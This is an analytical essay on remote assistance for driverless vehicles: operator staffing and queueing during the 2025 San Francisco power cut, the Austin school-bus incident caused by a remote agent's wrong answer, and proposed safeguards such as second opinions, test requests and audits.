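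Brandt et al. looked for signs of over-reliance in their online study of detection displays. They divided 114 people into four groups and showed each group seven simulated situations in which a vehicle had stopped. Three groups saw video with objects highlighted, and the fourth saw plain video. Highlighting did not improve people's understanding of the vehicle or their situation awareness, and it made no significant difference to their trust. This is mild evidence that such displays help less than designers hope, at least when people only watch.

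The exception was complacency, meaning a relaxed attitude to supervising the automation. The four groups differed significantly overall, with average ratings from 2.75 for boxes to 3.14 for coloured shapes on a five-point scale, but the effect was small and no two groups differed significantly from each other. The ratings also measure an attitude, not over-reliant behaviour such as approving a path because no box appears in it. Participants had no paths to approve, and because the simulated detection was perfect, trusting it completely would have been right.

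A direct test would mix unsafe proposals with safe ones and count two kinds of error, unsafe proposals that people approve and safe ones that they reject. It would need a fairly large number of unsafe proposals. If people approve each unsafe proposal with probability *p*, they catch all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* as the highest error rate still plausible after a perfect result.

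The 34 participants each cleared the puddle three times in the timed trials, or 102 times in all. Even if every puddle had hidden a real obstacle and everybody had noticed it, the true error rate could still have been about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unsafe proposals with no wrong approvals, and somewhat more in practice, because answers from the same person are not fully independent.

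Such an experiment is feasible. If one proposal in ten were unsafe, including 300 unsafe proposals would require 3,000 requests. If 35 people shared the requests and spent 20 seconds on each, every person would spend about half an hour answering. The experiment would greatly improve on what the existing studies measured, and it could compare a plain "approve" button with a screen where people answer whether the van is parked.

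However, people who see an unsafe proposal every few minutes will stay alert. In a working fleet, perhaps one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, so an operator might approve hundreds before seeing a bad one. Reproducing that in a laboratory would take 300,000 requests, or about 1,700 hours at 20 seconds each. Only a company that already has operators working could collect that many answers.

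## How many operators a fleet needs, and what happens when requests pile up

In the experiments, someone was always ready to handle a request, but the operators in a control centre may all be busy, and the vehicle then has to wait before anyone looks at its request. The wait depends on how often vehicles send requests, how long each one takes to answer and how many operators are on duty.

### The load on a control centre

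The average number of operators kept busy is

*A = λ · s*

where *λ* is the number of requests per minute and *s* the number of minutes an operator spends on each. Suppose that 70 operators are on duty and a request takes 30 seconds, which lies within the range of average times measured in laboratories. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 120 arrive, *A* is 60, so on average 60 of the 70 operators are busy, or 86%.

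The ten free operators look like a comfortable reserve, but requests do not arrive evenly. Call centres estimate the effect with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. With *N* operators on duty, the probability that a new request has to wait is

*P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X)*, where *X = (Aᴺ/N!) · N/(N − A)*

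and the average wait, counting requests that do not wait at all, is

*W = P · s / (N − A)*

The term to watch is *N − A*, the average number of free operators. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit. For 70 operators and 30-second requests, the formulas give these results:

| Requests per minute | Operators busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 86% | 15% | 0.4 seconds |
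| 130 | 93% | 44% | 2.6 seconds |
| 138 | 99% | 86% | 26 seconds |

From the first row to the last, requests rise by 15% and the average wait becomes about 60 times as long. A manager who sees waits of under a second at 120 requests a minute could easily overestimate the centre's spare capacity.

At 160 requests a minute, the formula no longer applies, because the operators can handle only 140 and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 vehicles are waiting, and a new request waits 200/140, or about 1.4 minutes. If the rate then falls back to 120, the operators can reduce the backlog by only 20 requests a minute, so clearing it takes another ten minutes. After an hour at 160, the wait would be almost nine minutes, and clearing the backlog would take another hour.

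Requests wait longer at small centres. Seven operators who receive 12 requests a minute are also 86% busy, but 61% of their requests have to wait, and the average wait is 18 seconds instead of 0.4. With 70 operators, someone finishes a request about every half second, compared with about every four seconds with seven. A company that divides its operators by city, vehicle type or qualification loses part of the advantage of a large pool. The German requirement for training by each vehicle's manufacturer pushes service providers towards such divisions.

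### What outsiders know about real fleets

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The 70 include its Event Response Team, which also deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer people were available for ordinary requests. But some of the vehicles are always parked or charging.

Remote driving needs far more operators than remote assistance because a remote driver is busy for as long as the truck is moving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses climbed steeply once a fleet of remotely driven trucks had fewer than 0.6 operators per vehicle, or about one operator for every 1.7 trucks.

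A ratio alone does not show whether a fleet has enough operators. Waymo's vehicles provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer at most three or four requests per ride. The real number may be far lower, since a company needs enough agents for busy evenings. Calculating the load requires the time each request takes and the rate of requests, which all seven companies refused to disclose to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

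Published disengagement figures are a poor substitute for figures on requests. Goodall cites his earlier estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. It assumes that each vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's automation disengaged in California in 2018. At that rate, 3,000 vehicles driving around the clock would send about eight requests an hour and take up less than one agent's time. A company with 70 agents on duty presumably receives many more requests.

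### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The most detailed account of what happened to the robotaxis is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. A vehicle that requested a confirmation check at a dark signal waited there until an agent answered.

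For the first five hours, the vehicles had no notable trouble with unlit traffic signals. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot at about 3 PM, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, as it was getting dark, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to answer. Some vehicles waited at junctions where the signals were out and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

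Over the eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo points out that the total may also include waits in heavy traffic or behind other stationary vehicles. The total is therefore an upper limit on the number of long stops that dark lights caused. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so its figure must refer to stops, which averaged nearly two per vehicle.

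More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. This is reassuring about the vehicles' ability to recover, but in that figure a car that blocked a lane for an hour counts the same as one that waited two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. It also declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles, although it had published the worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

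According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles, and at least three hindered the emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the same surge of requests for the slow hotline. The overload therefore cut the company off from the people who could see which vehicles needed to move first. A control centre should reserve some staff for these calls, however long the queue of vehicles gets.

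Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The surge came five hours after the first signals went dark, which supports his view because Waymo had time to prepare. But the software also contributed by repeatedly sending agents the same question. Waymo's later remedies changed both the software and how the company manages its fleet.

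### Why averages fail

Erlang's formula assumes that vehicles request help independently of one another. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, when a shuttle stops behind a van and a robotaxi elsewhere meets a fallen branch, but not during a power cut, when hundreds of vehicles have the same problem at once.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) examines how to staff a control centre when requests arrive in batches. It considers a system in which software simulates several possible futures for a vehicle and sends each to a different operator, so that one vehicle occupies many people. The mathematics also applies to disasters, which the paper lists among the causes of large batches. The paper concludes that batches strongly affect performance.

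A rough calculation shows how many more operators a centre needs when requests arrive in groups. Suppose that 120 requests arrive per minute on average, and that the time each takes varies randomly around an average of 30 seconds. The work occupies 60 operators on average, whether requests arrive singly or in groups of 30. However, grouping raises the standard deviation, which measures how far the number needed typically strays from that average, from about 8 to about 30. To cover the average plus two standard deviations, a centre needs 76 operators if requests arrive singly and 121 if they arrive in groups.

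Daw and colleagues also distinguish between having enough operators free for part of a batch of requests and having enough for all of it. The two goals are the same when requests arrive singly. The stricter goal matters in a power cut, because the last vehicle in the batch to get help may be blocking an ambulance.

An emergency can also increase the time each request takes. If an operator needs 45 seconds to assess a chaotic junction instead of 30, 70 operators can answer only 93 requests a minute and can no longer keep up with the 120 a minute they used to handle easily.

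A vehicle waiting for help stays on the road, unlike a caller who gets tired of waiting and hangs up, and it may block other vehicles that then request help too. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. When this happens, answering requests in the order they arrive can fail to clear the road. For example, if three robotaxis are in a line and the one at the front asked last, answering the first two requests won't get any of them moving.

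Before Waymo explained the jams, Smith suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of operators would cause. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog, but not that its sorting was at fault. It told the hearing that it had created a triage system to decide which problems to deal with first.

The queue has a limit, because a vehicle already waiting does not usually send another request, but it reaches that limit only when the whole fleet is standing still. Goodall considers an extreme case in which all driving is automated and every vehicle on the road in Boston suddenly needs a remote driver. There would be about 147,000 such vehicles, nearly eight times the number of operators he estimates for the entire country.

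### Preventing the next backlog

Hiring enough operators for the worst day is the simplest solution but the most expensive. In the example with batches, 45 additional operators would have little to do most of the time. It is cheaper to give each operator several requests at once, as in the experiment with simulated road works. But *Introducing ROADS* cautions that its participants were alert and rested, and describes the real limits as how long vehicles can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable.

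Waymo has instead focused on reacting sooner and reducing requests. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This could save a lot of time, since in December about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of the service. If 160 requests arrived each minute and operators could handle 140, a 55-minute delay would create a backlog of 1,100 requests and a wait of nearly eight minutes. Acting after five minutes would limit the backlog to 100 and the wait to about 43 seconds. However, an alert for dark signals may miss a surge caused by flooding or fog. An alert based on waiting times would catch any surge, but only after vehicles had begun to wait.

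The company can also mark a whole region as having a blackout. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that vehicles in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that are out. This is the most promising remedy, because hundreds of vehicles were sending much the same request. If half of the 160 requests a minute concerned dark traffic lights, removing them would keep the 70 operators busy only 57% of the time.

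But a single mistake now affects every vehicle in the region. Marking a power cut also doesn't show whether a police officer is directing traffic at a particular junction, or whether drivers on the other road are stopping, so vehicles should still request assistance in those cases. The marking should expire unless somebody renews it, since the power may return to one street hours before the next.

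Cutting needless requests would also help on ordinary days. A company could look for questions to which operators almost always give the answer the vehicle predicted, and let the vehicle decide those alone. However, one unexpected answer in a thousand may have prevented a crash, so the company should examine the exceptions before it removes a question. Letting vehicles send fewer requests whenever the queue is long would be riskier still, because the amount of checking at a junction would then depend on how busy the control centre was, and would be lowest in an emergency.

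Suspending the service stops new trips but leaves the problem of vehicles already on the road. Driving them back to the depot may take them through more dark junctions and produce more requests, while parking them at once may leave passengers far from home. Suspension works best before the queue has formed, and a company should make that decision without waiting for city officials to ask. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, says that he asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road immediately and that the company complied.

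In November 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. That was sensible when officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel. Pausing would be much more serious in a city where many people had no other way to leave a flooded district. Companies also can't usually pause service before a power cut, because power cuts are rarely forecast.

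### Later incidents and the regulators' response

Waymo's vehicles disrupted traffic again in 2026, but the reported causes were different. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on 18 November and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day because of the flooding.

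The power cut therefore remains the clearest known case of too many requests for too few operators. Smaller backlogs could easily go unnoticed, because bystanders cannot tell a car waiting for an answer from one with a flat battery.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on an overload:

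- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- When local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes.
- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised.
- Remote assistants must meet standards for licences and training.
- The DMV may limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

The 30-second rule addresses the worst failure of the December evening, when a caller waited 53 minutes. The two-minute rule will help ambulances, but it could also create a batch of requests, because every vehicle in the area has to find a new route at once. The power to limit a fleet may be the strongest measure, because the DMV can reduce the number of vehicles until the operators can cope. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, but Nusca (2026), in *What California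 regulators want from Waymo*, attributes this to vehicles that entered a construction closure and one that tried to get round police cars, not to a shortage of operators.

Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking, because the company had already identified improvements. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing and response times may change as fleets grow and vehicles handle more on their own. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance and is working on federal legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

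Waymo's argument is good against a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles. One operator for 43 vehicles may be more than enough for a fleet that rarely requests help, but far too few for one that requests it at every dark traffic light. The argument is much weaker against a limit on how long a vehicle may block a lane while it waits for an answer, because the company could choose whether to meet that limit by hiring operators or improving its software. A regulator could test compliance by running a drill in which several hundred simulated vehicles request help within a few minutes.

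## Wrong answers on the road and how to catch them

When a vehicle receives a wrong answer, few people outside the company find out, because the vehicle may just drive on. Slow answers are easier to notice because a waiting vehicle can block the street. The best-documented wrong answer comes from Austin, Texas, where the school buses carry cameras.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an automated vehicle passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was facing west, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended towards the middle of the road. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals to stop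 and stay stopped. It was light and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The NTSB gives this sequence:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
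5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them crashed.

The car acted on the agent's wrong answer, but the NTSB has not said why the agent made the mistake. Its report does not cover what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent looked at it, how many other requests were waiting, or whether the screen offered any answer besides yes and no. It also does not establish whether the car would have stayed where it was if nobody had answered.

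The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would arrive in early 2027 at the soonest. He warns against guessing at the root cause before then. The board can only make recommendations, but these may help other companies that would otherwise never learn what went wrong at Waymo.

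The NTSB gives only the order of events, but some news reports add a cause. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. If other drivers' behaviour lowered the software's confidence in what it had detected, the same misleading evidence may have influenced both the car and the agent.

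### The recall and the new federal inquiry

Waymo's vehicles have passed many other stopped school buses, and the company attributes the earlier cases to software, not operators. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form Waymo submitted to the federal road safety regulator, identifies the cause as a feature meant to keep its vehicles from holding up buses and other priority traffic. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some vehicles then stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

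Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. A week later, in the regulator's email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested after documenting 19 illegal passes of school buses. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, Axios reports in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer eight weeks after the update.

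On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the software update, and that the agency still has to determine their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

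The public therefore can't tell how many of the later passes followed an operator's answer. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) opens its account of the recall query with the agent in Michigan, which could lead readers to think operators were responsible for the other passes too. It also places the Waymo behind the bus, but the car was facing the bus and had a view of the side with the stop arms.

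### Seven ways to give a wrong answer

An operator can go wrong in several ways, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

| What goes wrong | Evidence in general | The Austin case |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the image | Plausible, but experiments rarely scored the answers | The answer was wrong about visible signals; the reason is unknown |
| Relying on an outdated image | Conjecture | Ordinary network delay is an unlikely cause |
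| Answering a badly framed question | Some: study participants found certain commands unclear | The wording was ambiguous; its effect is conjecture |
| Copying other drivers | Conjecture | Four vehicles passed before the answer; their influence is conjecture |
| Trusting the vehicle's proposal | Weak: one study found small differences in complacency | The NTSB mentions a question but no proposal |
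| Haste | Some: people under a heavier mental load felt they understood less | Unknown |
| Not knowing local rules | Conjecture | A poor fit, because the question was about signals and not about the law |

Network delay is unlikely to have caused the wrong answer, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent its question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past. Even a picture ten seconds old would have shown the bus's signals, unless the driver had switched them off and on again in between. A video feed that froze before the bus stopped could explain the answer, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests this.

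A more obvious weakness is that the question combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. An agent might also have taken "active signals" to mean signals that apply to traffic on the far side of the road. Asking "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" would avoid these misunderstandings, and if the answer to either is "can't see", the car should stay where it is.

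Other drivers are often a good guide. If they all treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, a driverless car should probably do the same. But on East Oltorf Street, the traffic could have misled an agent who used it as a clue, because one vehicle after another drove past the bus, the last just before the agent answered. The first three passed between the Waymo and the bus, so each may briefly have hidden the bus's signals from the Waymo's cameras. The fourth passed on the other side of the Waymo and would not have blocked the view.

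The agent may also have seen the flashing lights and pressed the wrong button by mistake. A better layout or a confirmation step would help prevent this, but more training in reading traffic scenes would do little.

### Twenty wrong answers in 100,000 requests

The companies do not publish error rates, so any estimate has to start from assumed numbers. Suppose 2,000 of a fleet's 100,000 requests involve a school bus with active signals. If operators miss the signals 1% of the time, they give 20 wrong answers that could send a vehicle past a bus while children are boarding.

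These mistakes would be hard to notice from the control centre. An operator who answers 200 requests per shift would see about four buses with active signals each shift and make one such mistake every 25 shifts. A supervisor who reviewed a random 1% of all requests would have an 18% chance of finding any of the 20 mistakes.

A second operator could catch most of these wrong answers. Suppose the vehicle may proceed only if two people separately answer "No". If their mistakes are independent, the second operator misses 1% of the 20 buses that the first one missed. That leaves 0.2 wrong answers per 100,000 requests, or one in 500,000.

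However, two people looking at the same picture are unlikely to make fully independent errors. If low sun hides the flashing lights from the camera, it hides them from both operators. If the second operator repeats 30% of the first one's misses, six of the 20 wrong answers remain, 30 times as many as if the operators were independent.

How much a second opinion helps depends on why the first operator was wrong. It should catch nearly all slips and lapses of attention, but few mistakes caused by a poor image or a confusing question. The company can make the two answers more independent by hiding the first answer from the second operator, showing a different camera view, and asking a different question, such as whether a school bus's stop arm is out instead of whether its lights are flashing.

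Only a "No" about a school bus needs a second opinion, and checking every answer would double the work. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 requests are about school buses. Operators will answer "No" to roughly 8,000 of them, so checking those answers adds about 8% to the number of decisions. If the second operators wrongly report active signals 1% of the time, about 80 more vehicles will wait unnecessarily. The added delay seems minor, because a bus picking up children usually moves on quickly.

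None of the companies' replies to Senator Markey describes routine second opinions. Motional's supervisors and Waymo's Event Response Team can help only if somebody realises that a case is difficult, and an agent who is confidently wrong has no reason to consult anyone.

### When the vehicle should doubt the answer

A vehicle cannot fully check an answer about what a scene means, but it can compare the answer with what it has already detected. Let *q* be the vehicle's own estimate of the probability that the signals are active, *m* the share of active signals that operators miss, and *f* the share of inactive signals that they wrongly report as active. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

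*q · m / (q · m + (1 − q) · (1 − f))*

If *m* and *f* are both 1%, the formula gives these results:

| The vehicle's estimate before asking | After a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% |

When the vehicle estimates a 50% chance that the signals are active, an operator who is right 99% of the time gives an answer reliable enough for many purposes. But if the vehicle's estimate is 99%, a "No" from the same operator still leaves a 50% chance that they are active, and driving on would be reckless. The formula assumes that the vehicle's and the operator's errors are independent and that the vehicle's estimate is realistic. A company would have to test both assumptions.

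The Waymo on East Oltorf Street had stopped by itself, so its software must have given some weight to the possibility of a school bus with its signals on, though how much is not public. If the estimated probability was high, a one-word answer should not have been enough to override it. If it was low, the request for help was justified, but the car's perception of the bus was poor in clear daylight.

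A fixed rule would be simpler than a calculation. If the vehicle has detected flashing red lights or a stop arm on what may be a school bus, a single "No" should not release it. It would wait until the signals turn off or two people agree that they were never on. This rule would occasionally hold up a vehicle behind a broken-down bus whose stop arm is stuck, and the company would have to pass the case to a specialist team or send somebody out. The rule also would not help a vehicle that failed to detect the signals.

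Waymo could have introduced such a rule within days of the January incident, without waiting for the NTSB to explain the agent's mistake. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for suspending its service when its vehicles are known to break traffic rules. Suspending the operators' power to release a vehicle from one kind of stop is a much smaller step, so the threshold should be lower.

### Test requests with known answers

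A company can measure its operators' mistakes by planting test requests among the real ones. The operator sees a recorded scene that looks like any other request, the company knows the right answer, and no vehicle acts on the reply. Waymo already uses playback of recorded events in training, so realistic tests should not be hard to produce. Zoox says in its reply that it regularly tests and audits its operators' performance, but does not mention planting tests in live work.

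Planted requests have two advantages over a scheduled exam. Operators don't know when they are being tested, so the results reflect how they normally work. The tests also make rare events more common. If an operator would otherwise see four buses with active signals in a shift, adding two more would give them more reason to look properly each time.

The tests are much better at measuring a workforce than an individual. As in the laboratory experiments, it would take about 300 tests without a miss to show that the error rate is below 1%. At two tests per operator per shift, a hundred operators could complete 300 tests in two shifts, but one operator would need 150. A company should therefore use the results mainly to find bad questions and unclear images, and be slow to judge a person on a single miss.

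Planted tests take up operators' time, so the company should not send them while real vehicles are waiting. Some tests should show scenes in which the right answer is "can't tell". Otherwise operators may learn that every picture has a clear answer.

### Training

Training varies widely between the companies. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility begins with a "multi-day bootcamp" and simulations, then lets trainees assist real vehicles, first away from public roads and later on them, under supervision. Waymo requires its agents to pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer live ones, and to recertify every six months. It also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition.

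If Waymo's system worked as its reply to Markey describes, the agent in Michigan had passed a test for this type of question, so a certificate does not rule out a wrong answer. The question may even have been easy by the test's standards, since the bus was standing in daylight with its lights flashing. Training is more likely to help with mistakes caused by ignorance, such as not knowing what a police officer's gesture means, than with slips or lapses of attention.

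When a review finds that an operator could have handled a session better, May Mobility turns it into a training simulation. If every company used the Austin recording as a standard exercise, new operators could learn that a line of cars passing a bus does not prove that passing is allowed.

### Shifts and pressure

Four companies give some detail about working hours.

| Company | Time at work | Breaks |
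|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and further breaks away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours, just under 7 of them active | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7½ hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Waymo | About 9 hours, including a 9 PM–6 AM shift | Agents may log out when tired |

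May Mobility's fixed breaks look safer than relying on people to notice their own fatigue, which tired people often judge poorly. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the most worrying, especially at night, although its operators may have long quiet periods. Interiano says Aurora has a fatigue programme and does not penalise people who report being tired. Planted tests would show whether these measures are enough. If operators miss twice as many tests in the eleventh hour as in the second, the shifts are too long.

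The agent gave the wrong answer at 8:55 AM Michigan time. The NTSB has not said which shift the agent was on. If it was the 5 AM–2 PM shift that Waymo gives as an example, the agent would have been at work for almost four hours, which is not unusually long but doesn't prove the agent was rested.

A queue of waiting vehicles can also make operators hurry. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and, when necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of available robotaxis. This prevents haste better than telling operators to take their time, because it removes the reason to hurry.

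### Logs, reviews and an outside audit

To find out why an operator was wrong, investigators need to see what the operator saw. May Mobility records its operators' screens throughout the shift, and Aurora records each session from the moment an operator opens the software. Waymo logs every interaction, but it did not say in its reply whether the log includes the picture on the agent's screen. With that picture, investigators of the Austin case could quickly rule out several of the explanations in the table.

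Recordings help only if somebody reviews the right ones. Tesla audits a random selection of requests to check whether operators took the correct action, and Waymo uses sampled events in monthly coaching. Random samples catch common mistakes but often miss rare ones. Having slower, more accurate software re-examine the recording after every "No" about a school bus, and passing any disagreement to a person, would be more effective. The vehicle has usually come closer to the bus by then, so the later images may show whether the answer was right.

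How a company responds to mistakes affects how many its agents report. After a mistake, Waymo withdraws an agent's certification until they have had remedial training. This keeps someone who has misunderstood something from repeating the error, but it also gives an agent who notices their own mistake a reason not to report it. Aurora investigates how the error occurred and may change its software or procedures. A company could combine the two by taking everyone who makes a serious mistake off live requests for a short time, while treating those who report their own mistakes more leniently. Operators also need a button that withdraws an answer, because someone who notices a mistake immediately may still be able to stop the vehicle.

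In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published the industry's own guidance, *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*. According to Interiano, it covers training and the response to a request, and leaves it to the ADS alone to determine how to carry out a suggestion safely. Aurora says it conforms to the guidance. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, and the auditors, who spent several days at a control centre, confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice.

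An outside audit is valuable, and Waymo believes it was the first company to have one against this document. The audit examined training, procedures and whether the work counted as remote assistance, but Waymo does not report that the audit measured how often agents were wrong. The agent in Michigan did nothing that the guidance, as Interiano describes it, would forbid, because the agent gave advice and the ADS drove the car.

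Public reporting has a similar gap. Markey asked each company about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said there had been none. Zoox and May Mobility referred to their federal crash reports, but those would not include a pass like the one in Austin, because the vehicle hit nothing. Waymo treated the question as confidential in a letter dated 17 February, five weeks after its agent's wrong answer. The NTSB made the case public on 3 March.

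Koopman notes that most of the school-bus reports come from Austin because the buses there have enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus. Most other questions that operators answer involve no camera and no obvious victim. If companies had to report every traffic violation that follows an operator's answer, even without a crash, many more of these mistakes would be revealed, though the companies would still have to find them.

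### Does the vehicle really decide?

Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues that the Austin case "casts doubt" on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, and why the car followed the advice.

The third question is the important one, and the first two are probably not relevant here. The agent was in Michigan, and the office's objection to foreign licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The signals were on before the car sent its request and after it drove off, so a short delay would not have hidden them.

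The companies generally reply that operators only advise and the vehicle decides. This accurately describes what happened in Austin, where the agent supplied one word and the ADS determined when to start, how fast to go and where to steer. But the ADS started because of that word. The vehicle's authority to reject an answer gives little protection if it has no independent way to detect that the answer is wrong.

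Waymo promises in its reply that the ADS "can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe", which covers an answer about a bus as well as a suggested path. The case does not disprove this as worded, because the car may not have deemed the answer unsafe. A car can reliably reject a route that would hit a cyclist and still accept a false statement about a bus, so a company needs to test the two separately.

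Waymo accepts in its recall report that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than waiting. It also points out that the car's sensors were still looking for children as it passed, which could support an argument that the advice was not dangerous. This is a fair point, because the car would probably have braked for a child it could see. But a child who steps out from in front of the bus may become visible too late for braking to help, which is a good reason to make drivers wait.

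Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, passed the same bus. This is relevant to whether a Waymo is safer than an ordinary car, but not to whether it rejects bad advice. The Waymo had waited for the bus until the agent answered, while four other vehicles drove past.

Markey's office is therefore right to doubt the broad form of the assurance. One wrong answer made a stopped car break a law that protects children, and none of Waymo's safeguards prevented it. A single case does not show how often this happens or whether the other six companies' vehicles would have done the same. Those companies could find out by replaying the scene in simulation, answering "No" and seeing whether the vehicle moves. Waymo could add false statements like this to the checks it runs for every software release, if it has not already, and publish how many its vehicles accept.
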